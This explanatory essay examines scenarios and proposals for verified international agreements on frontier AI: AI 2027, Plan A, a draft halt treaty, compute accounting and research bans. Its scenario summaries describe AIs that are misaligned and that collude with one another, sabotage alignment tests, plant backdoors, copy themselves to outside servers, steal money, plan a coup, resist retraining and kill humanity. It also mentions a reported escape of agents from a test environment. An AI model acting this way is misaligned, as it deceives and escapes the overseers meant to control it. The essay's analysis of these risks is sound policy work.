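# Scenarios for verified international agreements on frontier AI development

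## What these scenarios are and what an agreement could check

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these systems, and some openly aim to build superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. Several research groups fear that companies will build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it, and they have described step by step how governments might slow or stop the work by international agreement. Because these governments do not trust each other, the proposals rely heavily on verification, meaning procedures that let one party detect whether another is breaking an agreement.

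The proposals take different forms, and what counts as fair criticism depends on the form. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* as a forecast. It gives their best guess, period by period, of how a fictional American company automates its own research, with one ending in which the race continues and another in which it slows. They called it "not a recommendation or exhortation", so the proper criticism is that events will go differently. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040* in July 2026. Better known by its subtitle, *Plan A*, it is a recommended scenario in which the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group wants this deal and predicts its effects, so a critic can reject the deal as a goal, or accept the goal and dispute the predicted effects.

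The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that argues for a halt, has written a draft treaty, which has no plot but sets out obligations that a critic can examine clause by clause. Governments also use the word "scenario" for exploratory work that neither predicts nor recommends. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK Government Office for Science, combines six critical uncertainties into five contrasting futures. It leaves out any policy response by the UK government so that officials can test their policies against each future.

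### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project wrote its policy as a story because it believes that most proposals for managing advanced AI fail what it calls scenario scrutiny, a test it explained in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. In this test, a writer tries to describe a plausible, detailed course of events in which the proposal makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already taken the actions that best serve its interests given what the others are doing. If the writer can't continue the story, or can continue it only by having someone ignore an obvious incentive, the proposal has a flaw.

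One of the essay's examples is the aim of beating China to human-level AI. Suppose America wins by a year, and Beijing declares an emergency and starts its own crash programme. The aim does not cover what Washington should do with that year. Another example is a law making developers liable for harm. In *AI 2027*, the leading company suspects that its newest system may be working against it, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company risks losing control if it continues, but stopping would give its rival the lead. The liability law does not help with either problem.

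The important warning for international agreements is that countries that would be racing without a deal are probably looking for ways out of it. A proposal that doesn't account for this relies on goodwill. The group originally wanted the two powers to agree on a pause before either had an AI that could program better than humans, but then noticed that much of the technology for verifying such a pause did not exist. It therefore added a crash programme for verification to an earlier part of the story.

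Passing the test proves little. The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which is reasonable to demand but doesn't guarantee the contract. A story follows one path and cannot easily show which details its outcome depends on, and its writers may overrate a future they have pictured so closely. A reader commenting on the essay raised a harder problem: leaders do not reliably pursue their country's interests. The reader cited American tariffs as an example. *Plan A* also exempts one actor from the test. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of its writing, explained in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the story simply stipulates that America is wise, while its rivals must behave believably. The scenario therefore tests whether a deal could hold once Washington wants one. It is much weaker evidence that Washington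 would want a deal, or would want this one. A commenter on the group's announcement of *AI 2040* asked why a government convinced that superintelligence was near would leave the AI companies in private hands.

### The race problem

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. According to the statement, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reprinted in his newsletter (*Import AI 467*), each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Anthropic had called for a coordinated pause mechanism in June and, according to a Fudan University summary of its report, conceded that a pause by a single laboratory would accomplish much less.

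Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the problem by its textbook name. In a prisoner's dilemma, two rivals each choose whether to hold back or press on. For example, each might get 3 points for pressing on while the other holds back, 2 if both hold back, 1 if both press on, and 0 for holding back alone. Pressing on then earns a rival 3 rather than 2 if the other holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the other presses on. Since pressing on is better either way, both do it and get 1 point each, when they could have had 2.

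These numbers change if each side can see what the other is doing, but not if they only exchange promises, which either could break in secret. If each party would discover a breach early enough to restart its own programme, neither can expect to keep the 3 for long, so the choice is between both holding back and both racing. Harack, Trager and colleagues make this argument for states in general in *Verification for International AI Governance*, and note that new ways of checking missiles widened the options for arms control late in the Cold War. The argument holds only if detection is quick and the party that kept its word can still catch up.

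The ranking of outcomes is debatable. A government that expected superintelligence to escape control no matter who built it would not rank winning the race as the best outcome, but it would be unable to tell whether its rival expected the same.

The argument that the danger justifies restraint depends on a series of predictions, which the AI Futures Project states bluntly. It says companies will probably build AI that is smarter than humans within one to ten years, without an adequate plan for controlling it. It expects whoever leads to have only a small lead, and so not to use it to be more cautious. Losing control of the AI may then cause extinction, while keeping control would leave a tiny group of people, perhaps one person, in command of the world's only superintelligences. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that racing at all costs "seems absurd" once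 one considers the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Some evidence supports the early predictions in the series. In July OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, which shows that developers are losing control of systems they already have. The prediction that such failures could lead to extinction remains a judgement about systems that do not yet exist.

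One objection to a slowdown is that it could mean forgoing economic growth and cures for diseases. Another is how little has been measured. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) finds real support for the claim that AI is taking over AI research, but limited evidence that this is speeding up progress; as of August, independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration. The paper still calls on the government to prepare, and its 23 recommendations include verification research. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that measures to keep the world out of a dangerous state can leave it more fragile, because when they fail they fail all at once, before society has built defences against weaker versions of the threat. Fortune (2026) describes a long-held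 belief that a pause would give China the advantage. A verified agreement is designed to address that worry, which is about slowing alone, but the objections about lost benefits and fragility would apply however well the agreement was verified.

### Why most proposals check computing power

Developers train a model by using software to adjust billions of numerical settings, called weights, until the model does well on enormous quantities of text and practice tasks. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. Training and inference both consist of arithmetic, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. *AI 2027* puts the training of GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ FLOP and that of GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, nearly seventy times as much. Both training and inference run on AI chips, specialised processors that companies install by the thousand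 in data centres. The computing power these chips provide is usually called "compute".

An inspector would care about the number of chips because it limits how much training a party can do in a given time. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and in practice runs at 40 per cent of that rate. It completes about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so a training run of GPT-4's size needs roughly 580,000 chip-days, or 5,800 chips for a hundred days or 58,000 for ten. A party that has fewer chips, or can account for how its chips were used, cannot have done the run in that period by those methods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call the corresponding procedure compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have been doing, lets the other side test the register, and shows that too few chip-hours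 are left over for a forbidden run.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, by a group of independent scientists, explains why the physical nature of chips makes an agreement easier to verify. Frontier AI requires compute. Large installations are hard to conceal, and their capacity can be measured. One party can withhold chips from another, which is impossible with an idea that has already spread. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, also manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, so a scheme needs only a few players to consent.

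Algorithms, the methods by which developers turn compute into ability, have none of these properties. A researcher can memorize a better training method and take it across a border, and a rival can copy or improve on it without any outward sign. Inspecting the finished model does not help much either, because, as the Board notes, present techniques for understanding a model's inner workings cannot reliably verify them to another party.

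An agreement that counts only chips loosens over time, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. *AI 2027* attributes about half of current AI progress to better algorithms. If the compute needed halved every year, a fixed limit on training compute would after five years allow models that would have needed 32 times that limit when it was set. To prevent this, the parties would have to lower the limit over time or restrict research too.

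Distributed training is the other main weakness. Today's largest data centres are the size of small cities, as Astral Codex Ten puts it, and draw the output of entire power plants, which makes it easier to find the chips that exist when an agreement begins. A party that meant to cheat afterwards would be unlikely to build another such centre. Scher and Thiergart expect it to link many smaller sites, perhaps of 5,000 chips each, into a single training run, so they recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than searching for secret buildings. A developer might also rent capacity in a country outside the scheme.

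Counting chips is much easier than learning what they compute. Inspectors could start counting soon if they were given access. Distinguishing a forbidden training run from permitted inference, without exposing company or military secrets, needs equipment that is not yet in place. Harack and colleagues judge that regulation of data-centre computation is unverifiable today but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted experts on building checks into the hardware itself, and their views ranged from feasible in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible. In August 2026, Fist and colleagues were still recommending building a fully verifiable data centre. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the interim, because physical inspection can often substitute for missing technology if governments admit the inspectors.

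### Enforcement, and five questions for any agreement

Verification ends when one party has established that another is cheating. Enforcement is what the parties do next, and Scher and Thiergart set it aside as a separate subject. Either can fail without the other. Even perfect detection won't deter cheating if the other parties only protest, and a severe penalty is dangerous when the evidence is poor, because the parties may impose it on someone who kept the agreement. Compute links verification and enforcement to some extent, because whoever controls the supply of chips can both count them and stop supplying them.

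Five questions bring out how the proposals differ.

1. What does the agreement limit? It might be the size of training runs, the stock of chips, certain kinds of research, or the ability of the finished model. "Pacing", as Fist and colleagues complain, could mean almost any of these. Scher and Thiergart would rather have governments approve each system on evidence that it is safe, and use training compute as a stand-in because the science of AI safety is too immature for that.

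2. How do the parties check it? States can watch from outside, with satellites and spies, or open their sites to one another. Harack and colleagues think that the outside view shows where the data centres and power stations are and little of what the chips are doing.

3. What follows a breach? The range runs from a formal complaint through a cut-off of chips to the use of force, and it includes the other side simply going back to work.

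4. How does development resume? Astral Codex Ten argues that a deal which does nothing for fifty years will probably collapse first, as several arms-control treaties did much sooner. Some proposals plan a negotiated resumption, a restart on terms that the parties have agreed.

5. What may AI systems later run? If development does resume, governments will at some point face a handover, the transfer of functions such as research, administration or defence from people to AI. A deal meant to buy a few months can leave that question alone. One that continues until superintelligence arrives has to answer it.

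## Superpower deals in the scenarios of 2025

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has two endings, each with an agreement between the United States and China. In both, AI systems far more capable than any person do most of the bargaining. After one deal, an AI kills almost everyone. The other brings peace and great wealth, but also a coup against the Chinese government.

The dates in *AI 2027* are less firm than its title suggests. In November 2025 its writers added a note explaining that they did not know when anyone would build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board). When they published, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In their later *Plan A*, the two powers agree on a pause in 2029, before superintelligence exists, whereas in both endings of *AI 2027* it exists by April 2028. The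 group seems to expect more time now, although *Plan A* is a recommendation and therefore weak evidence of what its writers expect.

AI 2027 extrapolates trends in compute and test scores to the end of 2026. The deals come after that and rest more on judgement, informed by about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. AI 2027 presents the race ending, which was written first, as the most plausible course of events, and the slowdown ending as the most likely way for people to stay in control. It describes the slowdown ending's assumptions about alignment, the work of making an AI reliably pursue the aims its developers intend, as optimistic.

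### Offers that the leading side turns down

In August 2027 of the story, American companies have 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, including 20 per cent held by the leading company, OpenBrain. China has 10 per cent. Its leading company, DeepCent, is two months behind and has been building on a model that Chinese spies stole from OpenBrain. China asks for an arms-control treaty without success, because the US government would rather widen its lead.

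A month later OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research. Its 300,000 copies make a year's worth of ordinary progress in algorithms every week. Agent-4 is also misaligned, and some OpenBrain researchers find signs of this. A committee of company and government representatives must vote on whether to keep using it, and the story has two endings, depending on the result.

In the race ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. By November, DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader fears that American AI could bring down his government, and his safety experts have frightened him about misalignment, so he offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees.

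In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, falls back on Safer-1, a system whose reasoning people can read, and loses its lead as a result. But the government has used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry, to give OpenBrain the use of rival companies' data centres, so OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's compute. China wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one. In December 2027 the diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator, and consider four ways of checking a deal.

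Spies and satellites could look for large training runs, but might miss one on a hidden, well-guarded site. Inspectors could confirm that chips were switched off. This is the most reliable check, but it is extremely costly because both countries would lose the use of their data centres. Alternatively, each side could register its chips with the other and enclose them in tamper-resistant boxes that report what the chips are computing. Finally, the two countries could use AI to perfect the lie detector and then ask officials whether they are cheating, though politicians would probably dislike this option.

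Both sides assume that the other would keep some chips hidden. The scenario treats this as tolerable in the short run, because a secret cluster with 5 per cent of the former compute could do research only about 5 per cent as fast. That is less reassuring once AI does the research. In a year, the hidden cluster would do as much research as the former compute did in 18 days. At Agent-4's pace, if that pace held, this would yield about two and a half years of ordinary progress in algorithms, compared with 18 days of progress with human researchers.

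The talks fail because neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither fully believes its engineers when they say the checks would work. In February 2028 the American AI system, Safer-3, presents three options, one of which is a deal. The President picks the option that *AI 2027* summarizes as "We win, they lose".

The prisoner's dilemma does not explain these refusals well, because the American government in the story is usually ahead and expects to win. Better verification might have saved the December talks, but it would probably have made no difference in August or November 2027, or in February 2028, when fear of cheating was not Washington's main reason for refusing.

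### One new AI on every chip

In the slowdown ending, the deal comes in July 2028. Safer-4, the American system, has been superintelligent since April and is aligned, but its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, is misaligned. DeepCent-2 secretly admits to Safer-4 that it cares nothing for China and offers to betray the country. The two systems divide the resources of outer space, with the larger share going to the stronger American side, and draft a decoy treaty for the public that promises both countries nearly everything they want. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy.

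The public treaty and the secret one share a means of enforcement. The two AIs jointly design a third, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to uphold the agreement regardless of later orders or attempts to retrain it. They also design chips that can run nothing else. In August the factories begin converting to the new chips, and over several months the two countries replace their old chips in step. International monitors check the replacement, after which Consensus-1 enforces the agreement.

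The same device appears in the race ending, in 2029. By then Agent-4 has designed a successor, Agent-5, to serve its interests, and the new AI far surpasses human geniuses in every field. Agent-5 has also secretly agreed to work with DeepCent-2 against the humans on both sides. Each AI alarms its own country's generals with accounts of the other country's weapons, which starts an arms race. The governments eventually agree to end the build-up and replace both AIs with Consensus-1, which they believe will want both nations to flourish. The AI Futures Project presents the compromise as real, but as one between two misaligned AIs. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost all people with biological weapons because they are in the way of its factories.

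Replacing the chips is supposed to make trust unnecessary. Suppose each country has 100 units of computing power and has replaced 30 of them. A country that breaks the deal controls only its 70 old units and faces 130, because its 30 new units will help enforce the treaty alongside the other country's 100. Later, when most of the country's chips run Consensus-1, they will also be used to find any data centres it has hidden.

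The protection is weak at the start, and weaker between unequal powers. If America had 500 units of computing power and China 100, and each side had replaced 30 per cent of its chips, America could break the deal with 350 units against 250. It would keep its advantage until it had replaced 40 per cent. Computing power is a crude measure of fighting strength, but the example suggests that replacing chips at the same rate does not make both sides equally secure.

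### When the AI systems design the checks

The two endings use essentially the same treaty and monitoring. The outcomes for America differ because Safer-4 was aligned before the bargaining began and Agent-5 was not. Inspectors could count the new chips correctly in both endings and be equally reassured, but no one could have learned from the inspection whether the AI was aligned.

The AI Futures Project argues that anyone who can align a superintelligence with a company's written rules can also align it with a treaty. That may be true, but in the race ending, an AI called Agent-4 works out how to align a successor and uses the method to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4. Governments would need to know how to align a superintelligence themselves, or have a way to confirm that the AI had done it as they asked.

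An episode set in June 2028 shows how hard confirmation could be. American diplomats tell the Chinese that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine the model's weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse. The Americans then offer a set of tests, designed by the American AI Safer-4, that China can run in its own data centres. Chinese officials have older models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans reply that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests, since it has in effect been running security at those data centres. The Chinese have no independent way to settle the matter.

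The difficulty begins before superintelligence. In December 2027, confidence that tamper-resistant boxes would work comes largely from the AI systems, which have a design for them, and China already suspects that its own model is misaligned.

China suffers as a result in the slowdown ending. Protests break out there around 2030, the government's AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them, and a bloodless coup follows that the AIs on both sides had planned for years. America's position is better but unsettled. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the group's later work, describe the endings of *AI 2027* as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, but the scenario is less definite about the concentration of power. A committee of between ten and twenty executives and officials controls the American AI, and *AI 2027* presents it as plausible that the committee gives up that control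 and equally plausible that it keeps it.

AI systems might not collude so smoothly. Agent-5 is much stronger than DeepCent-2 and might have no reason to share anything. The story also depends on each country having one dominant AI. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) drops that assumption and gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind. A secret bargain would then need more parties, and any of them might gain by exposing the rest. These doubts make this particular plot less likely, but they don't give a government a better way to find out its AI's goals.

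People could still verify a simple deal at that stage, because an inspector can see without AI's help that a data centre has no power. Boxes that let the chips keep working require far more trust in their designer, which is more likely to be an AI as AI improves. This is a strong argument for agreeing early. In *Plan A*, countries do so, and the handover to AI comes only after years of work on alignment. However, the equipment for verifying an early deal may not be ready.

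### The Centre for Future Generations' cooperative scenario

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, imagine states cooperating at that earlier stage, with people still in charge of the talks. Their think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, published five scenarios in July 2025, each with two endings. The scenarios differ in how fast AI progresses and how many actors control it. The centre's *The future of AI* calls them plausible trajectories for officials to test policies against, and *Advanced AI* does not present any of them as a prediction.

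In the scenario called "Diplomacy", a fairly small crime leads states to cooperate. In September 2027, a company called FrontierAI releases Nova, a general-purpose assistant. Months earlier, Nova had planted backdoors in the company's systems while helping to secure them. When a user presses Nova to make quick money by trading cryptocurrency, it finds one of the backdoors, copies itself to rented servers in several countries, and steals about $140,000, mostly by phishing, before the company and the US military's Cyber Command shut it down. Nobody dies, but within weeks AI safety is at the top of the diplomatic agenda.

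A summit in Washington in early 2028 establishes a Global AI Security Institute in London and shared funding for alignment research. The European Commission pledges 35 per cent of the computing capacity of its new publicly backed data centres to safety research. Plans for a UN monitoring agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, remain vague, and work on more capable models then resumes.

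The US–China agreement comes in 2029, after a cautious American company, EthosAI, announces that it can no longer make its newest model safe to release. Its filters catch 95 per cent of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, but one that gets through might help terrorists build a biological weapon. EthosAI asks both governments to ban models above a certain level of ability, including those that companies use only internally, because people could lose control of a system while it is still in training.

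The two presidents, speaking over a hotline that their governments set up after the Nova affair, agree to less than that. Companies may go on developing models internally but may not release more capable ones to the public. Both countries will tighten security at data centres and ban open-source models trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, about fifty times as much as GPT-4. The presidents choose these limits partly because they can check them. A public release is easy to see, while the hardware for monitoring research inside a data centre is not ready. The agreement addresses terrorism but not EthosAI's other fear. It would have done nothing about Agent-4, which is most dangerous inside the company that built it.

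In the first ending, "Licensed Utopia", researchers find a way to detect deception in models, and within six months they have a method for correcting it, in which older, trusted models examine newer ones. This largely solves alignment before the US, China, the EU and dozens of other countries sign the main treaty in late 2031. Companies may develop models up to a capability threshold, which the members review every year and can raise by a supermajority. A company that wants a licence must use standard alignment techniques, admit inspectors and pay a 25 per cent tax, which the members share. The IAEA enforces the treaty because there is no time to build a new agency. After a country outside the treaty tries to steal a model's weights, the members temporarily suspend new licences and tighten security. The economy grows rapidly, and a few licensed firms become very powerful.

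"Unstable Pause" starts from the same agreement of 2029, but here alignment research falls behind, partly because the agreement stops companies from releasing their best models. Outside researchers can test their ideas only on weaker ones, which may not be capable enough to hide deception. Diplomats consider putting monitoring devices into chips to verify a full halt, but worry that someone could remove the devices or secretly make chips without them. In July 2031 FrontierAI's chief executive tells a new American President that wide use of the company's research system would keep the country ahead of China. The President permits a twelve-month pilot in sealed government data centres, and Beijing starts its own within days. Both countries have loosened the limits openly rather than cheated, and generals on both sides treat the pilots as a sprint.

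In another of the five scenarios, "Arms Race", a truce limits military AI, which is much harder to observe. China proposes a pause on military AI in 2028, and the US refuses because it has no way to verify one. In one ending, war follows. In the other, a nuclear standoff frightens both powers into pausing selected military programmes, and outside auditors monitor data centres and chip factories with cameras and tracking equipment. The auditors can't reliably tell ordinary customers' use of a model from work that secretly improves it, so the governments restrict commercial AI as well, and the markets crash.

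## A draft treaty to halt development

The deals in *AI 2027* come after AI systems have taken over AI research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to act before that point, and its technical governance team has written a draft treaty for them to sign. The draft has fifteen articles, with numerical limits and a commentary. The team published it in November 2025, half a year after a paper explaining why it prefers a halt to the alternatives.

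### Four strategies

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sorts the possible responses to advanced AI into four strategies. "Light-Touch" is roughly the present arrangement, in which companies develop AI and governments mostly leave them alone. In a "US National Project", the American government takes charge of the race to superintelligence and uses the result to control AI development everywhere else. Under "Threat of Sabotage", the great powers slow down because each expects the others to attack any project that gets too far ahead. The institute favors "Off Switch and Halt", in which the off switch is the laws, institutions and equipment that countries would need to stop dangerous AI work worldwide, and the halt is the decision to use it, possibly for decades.

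Barnett and Scher rate each strategy on four dangers:

| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the team's own judgements, and they make the halt look better than it should because they assume countries have already set it up. The difficulty of getting there appears in a separate list of drawbacks. The low rating for the risk of war is the hardest to accept, because the treaty the team later wrote lets members bomb data centres as a last resort. Agreed rules and inspections should make such attacks rarer than they would be under threats alone, but they could still happen.

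Barnett and Scher reject the present arrangement because companies can't keep foreign spies from stealing their models, and because governments will probably step in anyway once AI matters to national security. A national project would have to keep its lead, avoid a war and align a superintelligence, all under time pressure. Sabotage can restrain AI development only while projects are secure enough to keep terrorists out but not so secure that rival states can't monitor them.

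The case for an off switch is easier to accept than the case for a halt. Someone who doubts that AI will escape human control may still want governments to be able to shut down a rogue system, and building that ability doesn't oblige anyone to use it. Barnett and Scher saw too little political will for a halt in 2025, so they made the off switch their main request. They leave open how development would resume, so they list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks.

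### The coalition and its limits on training

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) build the treaty around the United States and China but want nearly every country to join. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, another would probably catch up in a couple of years.

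The two powers form an Executive Council, which decides by consensus and can admit further members. A technical body under the council coordinates inspections and updates the definitions. Its director-general can change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Only members may own or make AI chips in quantity, which gives other countries a reason to join. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is a delicate case. Scher and colleagues suggest it accept the rules and the inspectors without signing, as it already does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

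The treaty lets developers use up to 10²² FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, for a training run without permission. Before a larger run, up to the Strict Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, they must give the technical body access to the training code and data, along with an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, after checking that the code uses only methods on an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal, although the technical body can exempt work it considers safe, such as medical tools or self-driving cars.

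A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, which is further training after a model's main training run. Without this limit, a company could keep improving one of the 50 to 100 models that, by the team's count, had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025.

The treaty would ban training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Its developer used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train it, three times the Strict Threshold. People could keep using DeepSeek-V3 and train it further with up to 10²³ FLOP, about a thirtieth of the original amount, but they would need the inspectors' approval for anything above 10²². Training a new model on the scale of GPT-3, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, would be legal with monitoring. A new model on the scale of GPT-4 would be illegal, since GPT-4 took twenty times the Strict Threshold.

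The treaty again uses compute as a stand-in for ability, which nobody can reliably predict before training a model. Scher and colleagues set the Strict Threshold slightly below the leading models of 2025 to leave a margin for better algorithms, and they describe all their figures as guesses that need more study. The low threshold matters more because the treaty presumes that any unauthorised run over it is an attempt to build superintelligence, which can justify the use of force.

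### Rounding up the chips

A country could evade these limits by training models on chips that nobody else knew about, so members must declare every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and open the site to inspection. Sixteen of these Nvidia AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any hobbyist would spend. Owners keep their chips, and large data centres can stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster may have to move it into a bigger building and use it remotely.

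Each member has 120 days to submit a register of its clusters, with locations and serial numbers where available, and must then update it at least every 90 days. Members must also give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip counts as working until the technical body certifies its destruction.

The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s, working at a realistic but optimistic efficiency, would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Larger clusters are much faster, and also easier to find:

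| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Planned registration | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | May be quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Challenging |

National authorities would require owners to report their chips and would compare the reports with manufacturers' sales records. Foreign governments would also use satellite images, interview technicians, and visit places with unusual power consumption. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting every aluminium smelter, in case someone has secretly turned one into a data centre.

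Clusters of around 1,000 chips are troubling because one could break the training ban in twelve days and match the compute used for GPT-4 in about eight months, and it is unclear whether anyone could reliably find it. The team estimates that smugglers have probably already taken 100,000 to a million H100s into China. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier draft, Scher (2025) describes how America and China might each "siphon a bit off to the side" before chips are rounded up and send some of their best scientists to a secret project. The timetable leaves room for this. The treaty text gives members 120 days to locate all clusters above 16 chips, but the plan in the appendix allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

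New chips are easier to track. TSMC's dominance makes its factories an obvious place to start counting, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. In the talk, Scher guessed that about three factories in the world make the main processor for AI chips. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and a plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Chip sales between members would normally be allowed. Sales of chip-making equipment would need the council's consensus, because a country could build up its own industry and then leave the treaty. The council could also cap how many chips the world makes each year.

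Inspectors in a data centre then have to establish what the chips are doing. The treaty lets them install cameras, measure power use and repeat some of the declared computations, among other checks. If these don't give enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off and the inspectors verify that they stay off. Military and intelligence sites may receive fewer foreign visitors and more automatic monitoring, though the team admits this could look unfair to other countries.

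The treaty lets existing models keep running, so it avoids the shutdown of commercial AI that crashes markets in the Centre for Future Generations' "Arms Race". However, when the team wrote the draft, it did not think existing models could do much to advance AI research. If existing models can do so by the time a treaty takes effect, inspectors will have to check how people use them as well as whether anyone is training a new one.

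### Better algorithms and the ban on research

Better algorithms would weaken these limits quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, five years into the treaty, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that would have needed about twelve times GPT-4's compute when the treaty began. Governments would also have to lower the 16-chip limit to less than one chip within three years to keep unmonitored clusters from becoming more capable.

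Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brought an efficiency gain of about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another such jump could undermine the treaty with little warning.

Scher and colleagues propose banning research into ways to make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The ban would also cover research into spreading training across hidden sites and into improving AI chips and their manufacture. It can extend to approaches other than today's machine learning, since some might need far less compute. Funding, teaching and publishing prohibited work would also be banned. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal. Because some progress might still occur, the technical body would test newly trained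 models and lower the limits if they were more capable than expected.

Even an imperfect ban can slow the erosion. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that making the work illegal would reduce the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. If progress fell in proportion, ten years at the higher figure would produce about as much improvement as one ordinary year, and a limit of 10²⁴ would then allow what previously took 3 × 10²⁴. But Scher calls the estimate speculative, and it assumes that progress still depends on scarce human researchers.

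### Checking what scientists do

The treaty requires each country to set up an agency that keeps track of who works near the banned research topics and can punish violations. American and Chinese officials may interview these researchers, track where they work and place auditors in risky organisations. As long as people do the research, there are few enough of them to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are crucial to frontier work, while about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

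In the later paper, Scher lists 28 possible measures without trying to settle which research should be illegal. In the most promising measures for known AI companies, software would automatically read their code and experiment logs and report only signs of forbidden research, so inspectors needn't see trade secrets. Similar software would examine what people ask existing models to do. Companies might also have to register research plans in advance and let inspectors install monitoring software on work computers.

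Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective methods against secret projects. One model is the American financial regulator's reward programme, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI version could also offer asylum to the informant's family. Scher also lists international search warrants, sting operations and lie detectors, although scientists have not shown that lie detectors are reliable for screening staff.

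Small experiments largely escape these measures. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 took less computing capacity than eight H100s to develop. He calls clusters of that size effectively undetectable, and the treaty would not require their owners to declare them. A team could therefore do this kind of research on lawfully owned chips, even though the research itself would be illegal.

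The team would still struggle to use what it found. Ideas that succeed in small experiments often fail in large ones, so the team would need more chips to test them and even more to train a powerful model. At a declared data centre, inspectors would read the training code and notice a method that was not on the approved list. Training at a secret data centre would avoid this check, and Scher regards such centres as the hardest problem.

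Secret projects become a bigger problem if AI can do the research. Today, a secret project needs both chips and rare experts, who can talk to an inspector or defect. With a capable enough AI, it would need only the chips and a copy of the model. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. When Scher and colleagues published the treaty in 2025, they judged it technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it.

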